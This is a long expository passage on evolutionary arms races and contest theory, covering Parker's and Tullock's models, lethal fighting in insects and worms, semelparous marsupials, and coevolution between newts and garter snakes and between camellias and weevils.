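An animal can stop displaying, but it cannot get back the material it used to grow its antlers. Geoffrey Parker analysed this situation in *Arms races in evolution* (1983). In his game, the better-armed animal wins without a significant fight, and each animal uses all the resources needed to grow its own arms, whatever its opponent has grown.

Suppose again that the prize is worth 100, and measure spending on arms in the same units. If every animal spends 40, each wins half its contests and nets 10 on average. A mutant that spends 41 wins every contest and nets 59. Slightly better-armed mutants have the same advantage at every level of spending, so no single level is stable. Above 50, the residents make a loss on average, so an unarmed mutant, which nets 0, also does better than they do. If unarmed animals take over, a mutant with even the smallest weapon wins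 every contest, and the build-up can begin again.

A mixture of levels solved the problem in the war of attrition, but it does not do so here. The natural candidate is a population spread evenly between 0 and *V*. An animal that spends *x* then wins with probability *x*/*V*, so its average winnings equal the *x* it spends. Average spending is *V*/2, and two rivals together spend *V*, the same total as in the war of attrition. But against a rare type that always spends *m*, the mixture gains *V*/2 − *m*, the same as that type gains against itself. An ESS would have to gain more than the rare type does, so selection does not restore the mixture when chance disturbs it. Rose proved in 1978 that the game has no ESS of any kind if animals can adopt every possible level, and *The behaviour of strategy-frequencies in Parker's model* (Gardiner, 1980) took this result as a starting point.

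Parker addressed this by separating what an animal invests from the weapons it ends up with. A stag may inherit a tendency to invest a certain amount in antlers, but food, disease and luck also affect how large they grow. Investing slightly more than a rival then raises the chance of winning only slightly, instead of from a half to one. Parker found that a single level of investment can usually be stable under these conditions.

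In this invented example, equally matched animals invest less in arms when luck has more influence. Let *d* be an animal's lead in investment over its rival, and let its chance of winning be 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*s*)). A larger *s* means more influence for luck, and a lead of size *s* wins 73 per cent of the time. When the rivals have invested equally, one more unit of arms raises an animal's chance of winning by about 1/(4*s*). Suppose arms of size *x* reduce fitness by *x*²/20, so that one more unit reduces it by about *x*/10. If winning adds 100 to fitness, the gain and loss from one more unit balance at *x* = 250/*s*.

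If *s* is 20, each animal spends about 8 on arms. If *s* is 10, each spends about 31, and two rivals together use up more than 60 per cent of the prize. If *s* is 5, the balance point is 125 each, but unarmed mutants would do better long before spending reached that level, so there is no ESS. Parker also found that some combinations of luck and cost leave no stable level.

In the examples so far, the fitness lost by investing in arms is subtracted from the benefit of winning. Parker also considered arms that raise the risk of dying before the contest, so that fitness is the chance of surviving multiplied by the benefit of winning. He thought this version fits males that compete for females. The stable level of risk rises as fewer males hold the available females, which suggests that males should be larger and better armed, relative to females, in species with larger harems. If most males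 never mate, a male gains little by surviving with poor weapons. Investment should also be highest where most rivals are small and poorly armed, as is often the case in animals that grow throughout life.

Parker extended the game to opponents of different kinds, such as predators and prey or parents and offspring, and found that each side is likely to have its own stable level of investment. Levels can also differ within a species. *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament*, a course exercise by Geritz and Kisdi (2007), describes a model in which a population can split into types of different sizes. Two such types can sometimes disarm as they evolve together, although being larger than an opponent still helps an animal win.

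### When the bigger spender usually wins

Gordon Tullock, an economist, proposed a model in 1980 for groups that spend money to win a government favour. Each contestant's chance of winning depends on its share of the spending. If contestant *i* spends *x*ᵢ, its chance is

*x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ).

The exponent *r*, the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning. If one of two contestants spends twice as much as the other, its odds of winning are two to one when *r* is 1 and four to one when *r* is 2. As *r* grows without limit, the contest approaches one in which the bigger spender always wins and the losers still lose what they spent, as in Parker's game without luck.

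Suppose first that each contestant spends whatever brings it the largest net gain, given what the others spend. This is the ordinary economic solution, a Nash equilibrium. If a contestant raises its spending *x* by one per cent, its odds of winning rise by *r* per cent. In terms of its chance of winning, *p*, one more unit of spending adds *rp*(1 − *p*)/*x*. When all *n* contestants spend the same amount, *p* is 1/*n*, so the extra unit adds

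*r*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*)

to the chance of winning. Contestants stop when that gain, multiplied by *V*, equals the one unit it costs. Each then spends *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With two contestants, a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, each spends 25 and the total is 50.

Selection acts on relative fitness, which can change the result if the contestants make up the whole population. In 1988 Mark Schaffer defined the ESS for populations that small. With only *n* individuals, a mutant's behaviour noticeably affects how well the others do. The mutant spreads if it does better than the others, even if it would have done better by behaving as they did.

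When a mutant raises its chance of winning, each rival's chance falls by 1/(*n* − 1) of that gain, so the mutant's lead over the average rival grows by *n*/(*n* − 1) times the gain. Contestants keep raising their spending until this larger benefit equals the cost. Each then spends *rV*/*n*, which is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the ordinary amount. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) first showed that this solution is stable and differs from the ordinary one. With two contestants, a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, each spends 50, so their total spending equals the prize.

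| Contestants (*V* = 100, *r* = 1) | Ordinary spend each | Ordinary total | Finite-population ESS each | Finite-population total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

### Why harming a rival can pay

Suppose two contestants each spend 25 and net 25. If one raises its spending to 50, it wins two thirds of the time and nets only 16.7, but its rival nets only 8.3. If these two are the whole population, the bigger spender leaves a larger share of the next generation. Biologists call this behaviour spite, because the animal harms itself to harm another more. Spite can also keep spending high. When both spend 50 and net nothing, one that cuts back to 25 nets 8.3, but its rival nets 16.7, so the type that spends less declines.

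Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove that mutual spite, in which two contestants each put a negative weight on the other's gains, can only make both worse off.

The benefit of spite shrinks quickly as rivals become more numerous, because the harm is spread over more of them. It also shrinks when a contest between two animals is one of many. If 100 animals meet in random pairs, an animal that harms its opponent improves its position relative to that opponent but not relative to the other 98. The same calculation then multiplies the ordinary spend of 25 by 100/99, so each animal spends 25.3 instead of 50. *The evolutionarily stable strategy, animal contests, parasitoids, pest control and sociality* notes that biologists usually study contests between individuals drawn at random from a large population, while economists study contests between particular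 actors. For most animals, 25 is therefore probably a better prediction than 50. The higher figure might apply to a few animals isolated together, if their offspring compete mainly with each other.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

Total spending in the finite-population ESS is *rV*, so it exceeds the prize whenever *r* is greater than 1. With two contestants and *r* = 1.5, each spends 75 on a prize of 100 and loses 25 on average. A contestant that dropped out would lose nothing, but its rival would win and gain 25, so the type that drops out would still do worse than the type that spends. In the ordinary equilibrium, on average, contestants never spend more than the prize is worth, because any of them could spend nothing instead.

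Total spending can exceed the prize by more when there are fewer contestants. The formula *rV*/*n* holds only while *r* is no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), which limits the total to 200 for two contestants and 111 for ten. In *Is it really Overdissipation?*, Leininger (2019) calculates a mixed solution with the same average totals for contests that the biggest spender always wins.

Overdissipation can occur even when a contest is not highly decisive. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, added a fixed entry cost, such as the energy an animal uses to travel to a mating ground. Take three contestants, a prize of 100, *r* = 0.75 and an entry cost of 10. In the evolutionary equilibrium, all three enter and each spends a further 25 on the contest, so together they spend 105, compared with 80 in the ordinary equilibrium. If entry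 is free but each contestant takes part only with some probability, overdissipation again requires *r* to exceed 1 and participation to be likely enough.

Gu and colleagues report that people in laboratory contests often spend more than the prize is worth, but this is poor evidence that selection has made them spiteful. One experiment they cite found that impulsiveness explained overspending better than the alternatives did. Mistaken beliefs may also contribute. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth, although once overconfidence is high relative to the number of players, further increases make them spend less.

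A population probably could not overspend for long. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that the finite-population ESS relies on contestants copying whoever is doing best, even when everyone is making a loss. Under an imitation rule that Sano considers more plausible, spending may settle at the value of the prize when *r* exceeds 1. This objection is weaker for inherited traits, because animals do not choose their genes by checking whether they bring a net gain. But animals that lose 25 in every contest must make up the loss elsewhere. They are also vulnerable to less wasteful competitors from outside, because success is then no longer relative to the original few rivals.

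Leininger objects instead that the prize has been undervalued. In nature, he argues, whatever the winner takes comes out of a limited stock that its rivals could have used. The losers together lose *V*, or *V*/(*n* − 1) each. The difference between winning and losing, which Leininger calls the transfer value, is therefore *V* + *V*/(*n* − 1) = *nV*/(*n* − 1). He proves that the finite-population ESS for a prize of *V* equals the ordinary equilibrium for a prize worth the transfer value, and that, on average, spending never exceeds the transfer value. For two rivals and a prize of 100, the transfer value is 200, so spending 150 dissipates only three quarters of it.

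The proof is sound, but whether the transfer value is the right measure depends on what losing does to an animal. An animal whose stored food is taken by another is worse off by that amount, while one that loses a contest over a carcass neither rival had before loses only what it spent. Maynard Smith's definition of *V* as the whole difference between winning and losing would already include any transfer. Changing the measure also doesn't change the spending, since two rivals that each spend 75 use up the same share of their resources whether the prize counts as 100 or 200.

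### What makes contestants spend heavily

Dissipation and commitment share can differ widely. A hundred contestants may together spend the whole prize while each spends very little, and two birds may use up the full value of a slightly better territory and still raise most of their chicks. Taken together, the models suggest that individuals will commit a large share of their resources under these conditions:

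- The contest is decisive. Spending rises with *r* in Tullock's model and falls with the influence of luck in Parker's. The same was true of trees, which grew taller when each metre brought more light. If the contest is too decisive, however, there may be no stable level at all.
- The prize is large relative to the rest of life. Even full dissipation uses few of an animal's resources if the loser can do almost as well elsewhere. Leimar and McNamara reach a similar conclusion about dangerous fights, which they expect to evolve when winning now is worth a lot compared with future reproduction.
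- Contestants pay in advance and cannot recover the cost. This does not by itself raise the average total, since two evenly matched rivals spend *V* both in the war of attrition and in the mixed solution to Parker's game without luck. But it removes a way to save. An animal that meets a determined rival can stop displaying at once, whereas one that has grown heavy antlers has already paid for them.
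- There are few rivals, and their success depends only on how they do against each other. Fewer rivals give each contestant a better chance of winning, so each can afford to spend more. Chatterjee, Reiter and Nowak (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamics of biological auctions*, likewise found that average bids fall as more individuals take part, both when the winner pays its own bid and when it pays only the second-highest. Spite adds to the spending only if the rivals make up most of the population against which selection compares them.

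## Animals that stake everything on one contest

The contest models predict that animals will put the most effort into a contest when the prize is large compared with the rest of their reproductive lives. This prediction can be tested in some insects that fight to the death and in a few small marsupials in which every male dies within weeks of his first mating season. Measurements of horns, claws and other weapons show how far most animals are from these extremes.

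### When fighting to the death pays

Suppose an animal meets a rival that will not back down. If it leaves, it can expect *F* more offspring over the rest of its life. Winning would bring it *V* offspring on top of those. If it fights until one of the two is dead, it gets *V* + *F* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Fighting is therefore better than leaving when

*p*(*V* + *F*) > *F*, or *p* > *F*/(*V* + *F*).

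Between equally matched rivals, *p* is a half, so the condition becomes *V* > *F*. This is a version of the hawk–dove game, in which animals either escalate or retreat. Leimar and McNamara explain that escalation by every animal is an ESS only if the value of winning exceeds the loss from an injury. Here the injury is death, so the loss is all of *F*.

| Expected offspring if it leaves (*F*), when winning adds 6 | Lowest chance of winning that justifies a fight to the death |
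|---|---|
| 0 | any chance at all |
| 2 | 25% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 18 | 75% |

The two rivals' chances of winning add up to one, so the weaker animal never has more than an even chance. If *F* is larger than *V*, the weaker animal does better by leaving, provided it can tell that it is weaker. If *F* is zero, neither animal gains anything by leaving, however unequal they are.

In 1990, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied fatal fighting with a fuller model, in which animals do not know their chances in advance. They learn about each other's strength during the contest, with some error, and can give up if they seem likely to lose. Fatal fighting still evolves when *V* is large compared with *F*. Leimar and McNamara report that a version of this model fits contests between male bowl and doily spiders, which fight over females' hard-to-find webs. It accounts for whether a contest ended in a lethal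 injury or a retreat.

A small *F* can also undermine the conventions that let animals settle disputes with little fighting. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) argued that an animal that would lose every contest by respecting ownership has no reason to respect it if winning contests is the main way to reproduce. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

### Insects and worms that kill their rivals

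When several honeybee queens emerge in a colony, at most one can inherit it. They fight to the death even though they are probably close relatives. A losing queen has almost no other way to reproduce, so her *F* is close to zero.

Fig wasps make a better test because they vary so much between species. These tiny insects develop inside figs. In many species the males are wingless and mate with the females in their own fig before the females fly away. Some of these males have armoured bodies and mandibles large enough to cut off a rival's head, while others never fight.

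W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1979 that kinship explained the difference, with males fighting less in species where rivals are often brothers. A later comparison of 25 species from Malaysian figs, which Leimar and McNamara cite, instead found worse injuries in species where fewer females emerge in each fig. The average number of females in a fig ranged from about 2 to 575. The researchers gave each male points for his wounds, from half a point for a lost antenna to 8 for the most severe, such as a lost head. Average scores ranged from under 0.1 to 5.5, and in the most violent species 48 per cent of males had severe injuries.

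After allowing for the species' shared ancestry, the researchers found no significant link between injuries and relatedness. The number of females explained about 28 per cent of the variation in average injury. This fits the fatal fighting model, because a male who retreats can mate elsewhere in a fig with hundreds of females, but may never get another chance in a fig with two or three. But the result rests on only 16 independent comparisons, and the trend for severe injuries alone was not statistically significant when the analysis included all the species. The researchers estimated relatedness from sex ratios, so they could have missed a weak effect of kinship.

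Kinship may fail to restrain these males because brothers in a fig compete only with each other. Hamilton's rule predicts that helping a relative will spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the relative's gain and *c* the helper's loss. Suppose a male loses one unit by sparing a brother, and the brother gains five. If the extra offspring compete with the whole population, selection favors sparing him when *r* exceeds one fifth. But inside a fig, each extra mating by one male takes a mating from the others, so the net gain to the male's relatives shrinks from five units to one. Then *r* would have to exceed one, which is impossible. The plants in the first section held back for their kin because their seeds did not compete only with each other.

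Biologists have since found fighting between brothers in pollinating fig wasps, where it evolved at least four times. *Fighting in fig wasps*, by Cook, Reuter and colleagues, lists four possibilities: brothers in other species may never meet, males may avoid fighting brothers in the same fig, local competition for mates may be intense enough to outweigh kinship, or males may be unable to tell brothers from strangers.

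The parasitic worm *Steinernema longicaudum* invades an insect, kills it and breeds in the body for several generations. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that one male killed the other in more than half of the pairs of founding males, those that invade the insect. There was little evidence of killing among males that develop later inside the body. One dead insect can produce up to 300,000 worms, and a founder that kills its few rivals may father the whole first generation. A later male has too many rivals to eliminate. The two kinds of male also develop differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prize, but the result is in the direction the theory predicts.

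Short lives have a similar effect. Males of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis* live only five to eight days in the field, and *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* suggests that they fight to the death partly because each mating is a large share of their lifetime total.

An animal in a lethal fight risks its whole future, but this is not quite the same as using it up. The winner may be nearly unharmed, and the loser may have had little future left to lose.

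### Males that die after one mating season

Male antechinuses, mouse-sized Australian marsupials, die after one mating season whether or not they win mates. They mate at about 11 months old, in a season lasting days or weeks. Each copulation can last 12 to 14 hours, and males mate repeatedly while barely eating or sleeping. Their stress hormones rise unchecked, their immune systems collapse, their muscles break down, and every male dies within two or three weeks.

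According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, males die regardless of how often they have mated, and only castrated males survive. Testosterone sets off the hormonal changes at maturity. Males stop making sperm about a month before the season and rely on what they have stored. They make much of their investment before the contest, as stags do when they grow antlers.

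Biologists have disagreed about the cause for decades. In 1979 Richard Braithwaite and Tony Lee proposed that it was the food supply. Insect numbers peak once a year in these animals' forests, and a mother needs that peak to wean her young, so she has one litter a year. A male that survived the season would have to live another year to breed again. Braithwaite and Lee thought few males would live that long anyway, which would make *F* small. The rival explanation is sperm competition, in which several males mate with one female and their sperm compete to fertilise her eggs.

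Fisher, Dickman and colleagues (2013) tested both ideas in *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* by comparing 52 species of insect-eating marsupials from Australia, New Guinea and South America. The first results supported the food hypothesis. Mating seasons were shorter where the insect peak was more predictable, and mothers timed late suckling to match the peak. Males in species with short seasons put more energy into mating and were less likely to survive it.

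But predictable food does not explain why the males die. In the species with suicidal males, females often ovulate on the same days each year, in response to changes in day length, while insect numbers are much less regular. Among species in which few males survive mating, those with suicidal males also have shorter mating seasons and larger testes for their size, a sign of stronger sperm competition. Fisher and colleagues conclude that females intensify this competition by narrowing the season further and mating with several males.

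Female antechinuses can live two years and breed twice, although they share the males' habitat and even their nests. This provides another test of the food hypothesis, because if the environment alone made a second season hopeless, it should do so for females too. Females also benefit from the males' rivalry. In an experiment with brown antechinuses, males with more competitive sperm fathered young that survived better. Some of the males' effort therefore raises the number of surviving young, so less of it is wasted than the death of every male suggests.

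Food probably explains why there is one short season, and sperm competition why males put everything into it. Even a male that could expect offspring in later seasons can do best by using all his reserves now, if each extra unit of effort brings more offspring than the one before. Suppose he puts a fraction *e* of his reserves into this season and would expect 6 later offspring if he held everything back, so that he keeps 6(1 − *e*) of them. If this season brings him 10√*e* offspring, the gains level off, and his total is highest when *e* is about 0.69. If it brings him 10*e*² offspring, the gains accelerate, and his total is 5.5 at half effort and 10 at full effort, so he should use everything. Full effort brings 10 offspring this season in both cases, so the results differ only because of the shape of the curve.

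Antechinuses show some sign of accelerating gains, since dominant males father most of the young and die soonest. Yet Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez know of no thorough test of this model in any animal. The marsupial comparison is also correlational, so it can show that large testes, short breeding seasons and male death go together, but not what a male would gain by competing a little less hard and surviving.

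Male spiders have evolved similar behaviour at least seven times. A male redback flips himself into the female's jaws while they mate. If she eats him, he transfers sperm for longer and she is less likely to mate again, so he fathers more young. In other species the dead male's body, or a piece of it, blocks the female's genital opening. Females can often remove these plugs, and males of one species have evolved a structure that holds the plug in place for four hours. Some biologists think males that die this way lose little because they would rarely find a second female. Schneider and Fromhage objected that if males so rarely reached females, they would hardly need such elaborate ways to keep rivals out.

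### What ordinary weapons cost

Most animals that fight survive the season. Some have very large weapons, which make up more than half of body mass in a few species, according to O'Brien, Boisseau and colleagues in *The metabolic costs of animal weapons*. Male fiddler crabs, which have one enormous claw, are near the top of the range.

A weapon's weight is a poor guide to the energy needed to maintain it, however, because much of a claw or horn is dead shell that needs none. The same group found in *Muscle mass drives cost in sexually selected arthropod weapons* that living tissue matters more. A beetle may therefore use less energy to maintain a hollow horn than a crab uses to maintain a smaller, muscular claw. McCullough and Emlen (2013), in *Evaluating the costs of a sexually selected weapon*, described the long forked horns of a rhinoceros beetle as only a small burden despite their size.

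Some of the best evidence that growing weapons leaves fewer resources for other organs comes from leaf-footed cactus bugs, whose males fight with their thick hind legs. Young bugs can shed a leg and do not regrow it. In *Loss of Paired Weapons Leads to Larger Testes and a Lighter Load*, Boothroyd, Smit and colleagues (2025) made juveniles drop one hind leg, both or neither, then weighed the organs of 186 adult males. For their body size, males that grew only one hind leg had testes about 9 per cent heavier than those of intact males, and males that grew neither had testes 21 per cent heavier.

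The flight muscles, which make up about a seventh of a male's body mass, hardly changed. Growing weapons therefore made the testes noticeably smaller but had almost no effect on the much larger flight muscles. Males also use their hind legs for walking, so even the reduction in the testes is not due purely to investment in fighting. The smallest males seemed to respond less to losing legs, perhaps because they had fewer resources to divert.

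Weapons also use energy after they have grown. *Drop your weapons!* (2018) describes work by Ummat Somjee and colleagues, who measured how much an insect's metabolic rate fell when it shed a weapon leg. The rate fell less per gram of weapon in heavy males, so a big male needs less energy to maintain each gram. This may help explain why the largest males can carry weapons that are large even for their size, such as the antlers of the largest deer. In dung beetles, *Testing for Differences in Metabolism Among Females and Dimorphic Males* found no significant difference in resting metabolism between the large, competitive males and the small ones in any of four species.

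Resting metabolism accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the energy a wild animal uses in a day, according to *The hidden cost of sexually selected traits*. Even a weapon that used a quarter of an animal's resting energy would therefore take at most about 10 per cent of its daily total. That figure underestimates the commitment share because it leaves out the risk of injury and the energy needed to grow the weapon, carry it and fight with it. But these measurements give no reason to think the share is near one.

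A weapon's size can be a misleading guide to how dangerous contests are. Leimar and McNamara describe a common trend in which short, sharp weapons evolve into large structures for pushing and display. Honeybee stings and fig wasp mandibles, however, have stayed efficient at killing.

### How rare near-total commitment is

Breeding once and then dying (semelparity) is uncommon in animals, and rivalry is seldom the reason. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found reports of it in about 5,000 of the million named animal species. Biologists have proposed explanations for about 1,020 of those. For 96 per cent of these, the suggested cause is that adults are unlikely to survive long after breeding anyway, for example because their migration is dangerous or their soft bodies are easy for fish to eat.

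Pacific salmon show why death after breeding is a poor measure of rivalry. Salmon species that breed once use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves to breed, compared with less than 60 per cent in species that can breed again. Much of this energy goes into swimming upriver and making eggs. Males also grow hooked jaws and humped backs for contests over females, and male Atlantic salmon use more energy on these contests than on growing their testes. But the length and danger of the journey best explain which salmon species die after breeding.

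Only 30 of the species with a proposed explanation have males that breed once while females can breed again. These are the clearest cases of rivalry using up an animal's whole life, and they make up about 3 in every 100,000 named species. The true number is certainly higher, because biologists have studied few species closely and the count excludes animals that fight to the death but could breed again if they won. Lethal fighting seems rare too. *Phylogeography of lethal male fighting in a social spider mite* describes fights between males as rarely lethal across the animal kingdom.

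The best single predictor of lethal fighting is how poor an animal's prospects are if it gives up the present contest. Honeybee queens, fig wasps, founding worms and short-lived parasitic wasps all fit, and the fig wasp comparison supports the pattern across species. Poor prospects alone do not lead to rivalry. Mothers of the wolf spider *Geolycosa domifex* have to open their burrows to let their young out, and wasps then kill more than 99 per cent of the mothers. With no rival to beat, these mothers put their effort into their young. Male antechinuses are harder to explain by poor prospects, because some of them could probably live to breed again if they competed less intensely.

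## Predators and prey: what has been measured

Rival stags all grow antlers and competing forest trees all grow tall, but predators and prey usually evolve opposed traits, such as poison and resistance to it. A trait can have several uses and an animal usually has several enemies, so an extreme trait does not by itself show that a predator and its prey are in an arms race.

### What would show an arms race

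To show that two species are in an arms race, biologists need evidence that the traits on both sides are heritable, that each species exerts selection on the other, and that both traits have increased together. Nuismer and Week write in *Approximate Bayesian estimation of coevolutionary arms races* (2019) that only a handful of cases rigorously meet this standard.

Selection in both directions is the hardest part to show. In Nuismer and Week's model, an individual with trait *x* meets an enemy with trait *y*, and its fitness from the encounter is

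1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*x* − *y*))).

This is the formula for the cheetah and the impala in the first section, with an added *α* for each species that measures how much its fitness depends on the difference between the two traits. In an arms race, *α* is above zero for both species. If it is above zero only for the predator, the predator's trait follows the prey's, while the prey's trait changes for some other reason, such as climate. The two traits would still be correlated from place to place, so a correlation is not enough to show an arms race.

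The formula also implies that selection weakens when one side gets far ahead. If *α* is 1, an animal level with its enemy raises its fitness from 0.50 to 0.73 by gaining one unit. The same gain adds only 0.004 for an animal already five units ahead and only 0.011 for an enemy five units behind.

Snakes and trees evolve too slowly for anyone to watch a whole arms race, so biologists compare populations of the same two species in different places. Some populations may have escalated further than others. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes such variation between places as a possible sign of an arms race.

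### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, on the west coast of North America, carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. The toxin blocks sodium channels, the pores that let sodium ions into nerve and muscle cells. Muscles can't contract without the electrical signal those ions carry, so the toxin paralyses an animal and can kill it. The most poisonous newts contain about 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people, yet common garter snakes eat them. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* describes these newts and snakes as perhaps the best-understood case of coevolution at the molecular level in nature.

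Researchers measure a snake's resistance by timing it on a short track, injecting it with toxin and timing it again. They usually express resistance as the dose that halves the snake's speed. Resistance is heritable, and in some populations it is 10 to 1,000 times that of other garter snake species.

Much of the snake's resistance comes from a few changes to the sodium channel in its muscles, at the place where the toxin binds. In *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability during arms race*, Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018) made three versions of this channel in frog egg cells and measured the toxin concentration that blocked half the channels. It was 50 nanomoles per litre for the ancestral version, 65 for a version with one change, and 13,000 for a Californian version with four changes, which is 260 times the ancestral concentration.

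The Californian version of the channel also needed a stronger electrical signal to open, which suggests that it makes muscles harder to activate. Hague and colleagues found that, among 77 newborn snakes from California, those with two copies of the resistant version crawled more slowly than those with the ancestral one. Among 95 newborns from the Pacific Northwest, where resistance is less extreme, the channel version made no significant difference to speed. Speed probably matters to garter snakes because birds and mammals hunt them.

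Later measurements on muscle found a larger effect. Del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues studied two species of garter snake that had evolved resistance separately (*Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels of predatory snakes*, 2023). Muscles from resistant snakes could withstand up to about 100 times as much toxin, but their twitches were three times weaker in one species and five times weaker in the other. Each open sodium channel also let through 29 or 54 per cent less current, depending on the version of the channel.

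The two teams disagree about the mechanism. Del Carlo and colleagues found that resistant channels opened at the same voltage as ancestral ones. The results may differ because they put the snake mutations into a rat channel, while Hague and colleagues used a snake channel. Most of the snakes in the muscle tests came from the wild, so they may also have differed in other genes. But both teams found that highly resistant channels work less well, which makes muscle function a plausible limit on resistance.

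#### Matched and mismatched populations

Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, mapped the newts' toxin and the snakes' resistance to it at 28 sites from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used existing tests of 2,449 snakes. Average toxin ranged from none to 4.69 milligrams per newt, and snakes tended to be more resistant where newts were more poisonous (a rank correlation of 0.71).

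They then calculated how much an average adult female snake would slow down after eating a local newt. If the snake kept more than 85 per cent of its normal speed after eating even the most poisonous newt, the poison would protect none of the newts, and snakes would gain nothing from extra resistance. If every newt cut the snake's speed to below 15 per cent of normal, the snake would be helpless or dead and the newts would escape. Hanifin and colleagues counted a site as mismatched in either case, because the two animals could not exert selection on each other through these traits.

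| Sites | Newts | Snakes | Selection through poison and resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | little or no toxin | close to ancestral resistance | almost none |
| 4 | moderately to highly poisonous | the most resistant known | almost none |
| 18 | from weakly to extremely poisonous | roughly in step with the newts | possible, though weak at four sites |

The snakes were ahead at all ten mismatched sites. This is surprising if prey are generally under stronger selection than predators, but a snake can die from attacking a newt that is too toxic for it. Snakes may also have a genetic advantage, since a few changes in one gene can raise their resistance in large steps.

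Hanifin and colleagues think the arms race never began, or ended long ago, at the six sites with nearly harmless newts. At the four Californian sites, the newts' toxicity and the snakes' resistance both seem to have risen until the snakes were so resistant that they escaped the arms race. These traits are up to a thousand times higher at the most escalated sites than at the least, but selection today is not always strongest where the animals are most extreme.

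What happens after an escape is unclear. If poison and resistance are both a burden, newts and snakes should gradually lose them once they bring no benefit. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that this decline may explain the mismatches. However, Hanifin and colleagues found no mismatched sites with the intermediate levels of poison and resistance expected during a decline.

#### Does matching prove coevolution?

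A closer study of part of the map found good evidence that snakes adapt to newts but much weaker evidence that newts adapt to snakes. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) sampled nine sites along 611 kilometres of Washington and Oregon. The researchers compared each trait with the other species' trait, the local climate, and thousands of genetic markers that show how closely populations are related.

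Differences in newt toxin accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, while the snakes' relatedness explained little. In the newts, relatedness accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in toxin, and snake resistance explained essentially none of the rest. Along the coast, the midpoint of the change in toxin was 19 kilometres from the midpoint of the newts' genetic change, while the midpoints for snake resistance and the snakes' genetic change were 310 kilometres apart.

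Newts may therefore be poisonous in many places mainly because they descend from, or interbreed with, other poisonous newts. Snakes then adapt to whatever newts they meet. Hague and colleagues still think an arms race produced the extreme traits in places such as central Oregon, and that interbreeding spread the toxin outwards. Nine sites along one line are not enough to separate these influences cleanly, because climate and relatedness both change steadily from north to south.

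It is also uncertain how much of the newts' toxicity is inherited. Hanifin and colleagues cite growing evidence that newts make the toxin themselves, but *From Poison to Promise*, a review of tetrodotoxin, reports that nobody has found how any animal could make it, and that most animals that carry it seem to get it from bacteria. If newts depend on local bacteria or on substances from their surroundings, some differences between populations may not be genetic. Newts also had some toxin before the arms race began. *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts* traces lower levels back about 30 million years, and the newts' ancestors had to evolve some resistance to their own toxin before they could carry more.

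A trait can increase a thousandfold without a proportional increase in the resources invested in it. Resistant snakes make roughly as many sodium channels as other snakes, but a few amino acids in those channels differ, which reduces muscle performance. Biologists do not know how newts get the toxin, so they cannot say what share of the newts' resources it uses.

### Thick fruit walls and long snouts

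Investment is easier to see in the Japanese camellia and the camellia weevil, because biologists can measure the fruit's woody wall and the weevil's long snout with callipers. The weevil's larvae eat only camellia seeds. To lay an egg, a female drills through the wall with her snout. Her chance of reaching a seed rises with the length of her snout and falls with the thickness of the wall.

Across Japan, the average snout length of camellia weevils ranges from 9 to 19 millimetres, and the average wall thickness of the camellia fruit they bore into ranges from 6 to 20 millimetres (Toju 2009, *Natural selection drives the fine-scale divergence of a coevolutionary arms race*). The two are clearly correlated, with longer snouts where walls are thicker. At Hanyama, on the southern island of Yakushima, 13 females had snouts averaging 19.5 millimetres and bodies averaging 9.3 millimetres.

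Nuismer and Week estimated roughly how long the snouts and how thick the fruit walls would be without the arms race. They used male weevils, which have snouts but do not drill, and camellias that grow where there are no weevils. Both estimates were about 6 millimetres, and the most escalated populations have snouts and walls about three times that size. The camellia estimate is uncertain because places without weevils may differ in other ways. A related camellia that grows in the same area, *Camellia sasanqua*, has fruit walls only about a millimetre thick, so a much thinner wall is evidently enough to protect seeds from the weather.

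Toju tested whether weevils select for thick fruit walls at six sites on Yakushima, an island 30 kilometres across. Walls had to be 12 millimetres thick to stop half the drilling attempts at one site and 16 millimetres thick at another. Trees with thicker walls tended to keep a larger fraction of their seeds, but the trend was clearly significant at only two of the six sites. At three sites, including two with very thick walls, only about one drilling attempt in five succeeded.

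Nuismer and Week asked whether the pattern across Japan requires selection in both directions. They repeatedly simulated selection, chance and migration in 13 populations with different values of *α*, and kept the runs that ended close to the real measurements. The best estimate of *α* for the weevil was 2.37, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 2.94, so snouts almost certainly evolve in response to fruit walls. For the camellia it was 0.21, with a range of 0 to 2.40. Coevolution was the most likely explanation, but the map alone could not rule out that the walls evolve for another reason and the snouts evolve in response.

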